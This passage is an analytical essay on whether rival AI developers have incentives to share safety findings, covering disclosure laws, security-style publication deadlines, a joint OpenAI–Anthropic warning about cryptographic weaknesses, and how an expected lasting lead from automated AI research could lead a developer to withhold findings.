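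A launch can also force developers to disclose some information. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The federal government may learn about a model's risks earlier, because a 2026 executive order asks companies to voluntarily give it access to their most powerful models before release. OpenAI has agreed to take part, according to Quartz (2026). None of this guarantees that a rival will learn enough to fix a similar fault in its own model.

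Developers often keep launch dates secret until shortly beforehand, so B may not know when A has the most to gain by withholding safety information. This uncertainty can help sharing continue, as it can with other private end dates.

Any single launch is also unlikely to be the last. Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026 was its fourth model launch in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Google had openly withheld a finding before the first of these launches, rivals could have responded before the second.

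However, if each release window lasts four weeks and a new model comes out every two or three weeks, one window is always open. If the cost of sharing stays at 2 throughout, w must always be at least 2/3. For a patient developer, the exchange then has to last an average of three quarters instead of one and a half. But the cost might not stay that high, because each launch probably matters less when there are so many.

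### Deadlines that force information out

In software security, a fixed date can make disclosure more likely. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits until 30 days after the fix is released, so that users can install the update.

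The date works because someone other than the manufacturer knows about the flaw and has promised to publish it, so the manufacturer can't keep it secret by doing nothing. But before a review or a launch, a finding usually stays hidden unless the developer decides to reveal it.

Suppose an outside team will publish all of A's and B's findings at the end of the quarter. A can now gain only a short delay by withholding a finding, worth perhaps 0.2. But an early warning is also worth less to B, perhaps 0.6 instead of 3, because B will soon read about the finding anyway. A and B will then share early only if they give the next quarter a weight of at least 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, the same as before. In this example, the deadline greatly reduces the harm from withholding findings but doesn't make A and B more willing to warn each other early.

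AI developers could use such deadlines more easily for jailbreaks than for internal incidents. Outsiders can search public models for jailbreaks, but they need the developer's records to find the incidents. An assessor inside the company might find one, but could impose a deadline only if its agreement with the company let it publish on a fixed schedule.

The fault also has to be fixable in the time available. A company can often repair a program within 90 days, but changing a model's behavior may be harder. If outsiders published a method for extracting instructions for a biological weapon, the method would stay dangerous for as long as any widely available model remained vulnerable to it.

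### A joint warning without the methods

A 90-day deadline would not suit some of the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5, 2026. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organizations have to switch to different algorithms. Anthropic said the two companies had expected to finish switching their own systems in several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods after 90 days could have helped attackers long before most organizations had switched.

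Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use. In both July and December, the company had used AI to find flaws in cryptography, so it probably withheld the December methods because they were more dangerous, not because a date was approaching.

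The US government also influenced the timing. The companies consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, and the government referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on December 2, before the companies published their statement.

Because the rivals issued a joint statement, neither had to go first and attract all the attention. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell which company found the weaknesses earlier. In Ding's model, a rival speeds up because it infers from a warning that the sender is ahead. A joint warning without dates reveals less about who is ahead, although every other developer still learns that such discoveries are possible.

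This was also an unusually easy case for cooperation. Each company had found weaknesses of its own, so it had less to lose by discussing the subject with the other. If only Anthropic had found any, telling OpenAI would have revealed a capability that OpenAI might not have known was achievable. The statement, which OpenAI also published, is good evidence that rivals can coordinate a public warning about unreleased models, but much weaker evidence that either would share a finding the other lacked. The companies also set no date for publishing their methods, so they have made no promise that would eventually require them to disclose the rest.

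### A developer that expects a lasting lead

After most launches, a developer still has to deal with its rivals. An exception might be a developer that expected to stay ahead of them permanently. A permanent lead could arise if AI systems took over most AI research, because each generation of models would help build the next and the first company to reach that point might improve too fast for others to catch up. It would no longer need its rivals' findings or fear their retaliation, so the quarter before it pulled ahead could be a true last round.

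OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is about five quarters away, which is shorter than A and B's exchange. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. But in November, Google executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

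March 2028 is not a known end date, because OpenAI could miss that target and an automated researcher might not produce a lasting lead. Suppose A is about to automate its research and thinks there is a probability q that B will still matter afterwards. If B does, continued sharing is worth 16 to A. When every breach is detected, withholding gains A 1 now and loses it 16q on average, so sharing is worthwhile when q is at least 1/16. A would have to be about 94 percent sure of a lasting lead before it withheld.

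If a finding is sensitive or easy to hide, A will withhold it with much less confidence that B won't catch up. If A loses 4 by sharing, it will withhold once it is more than 75 percent sure. If A loses 1 but only one breach in ten is discovered, about 38 percent is enough. If the finding is both that sensitive and that easy to hide, A will withhold it even if it is certain that B will catch up. Findings about automated research would probably be both, because they arise inside the company and could help a rival automate its own research.

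The prospect of a lasting lead harms sharing in earlier quarters most when both developers know when the lead will begin. If both are sure that A will pull ahead after quarter 5, sharing can unravel backward from that point. If they know only that there is a 10 percent chance each quarter that one of them will gain a lasting lead, then w is 0.9 for a patient developer, well above the 1/3 needed for sharing.

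Such a lead may not be close. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within the same few months, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that area. But leads could last longer once AI does more of the research, so this is limited evidence about 2028.

Even a developer with a permanent lead could suffer from a rival's accident. Suppose its lead is worth 1,000 and a serious accident at a rival would cause governments to shut down all advanced AI. It should then spend 1 on sharing any finding that lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 0.1 percentage points. But it might prefer to persuade governments to stop its rivals, especially if sharing its findings would help those rivals catch up.

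Rules that take effect at launch could miss such a developer, because it might use its best model internally for months before releasing it. California and New York partly close this gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so officials could learn that a developer was pulling ahead dangerously without its rivals knowing.

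OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility that AI could improve itself, calls for "extreme caution". OpenAI added that technical work inside individual companies won't be enough and that developers need shared standards, including for when to slow down or stop. A company that privately expected to win the race might say the same, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a lasting lead. Binding standards would have more effect, because a leader that needed other companies' approval to resume development would still have a reason to care what they thought of its earlier conduct.
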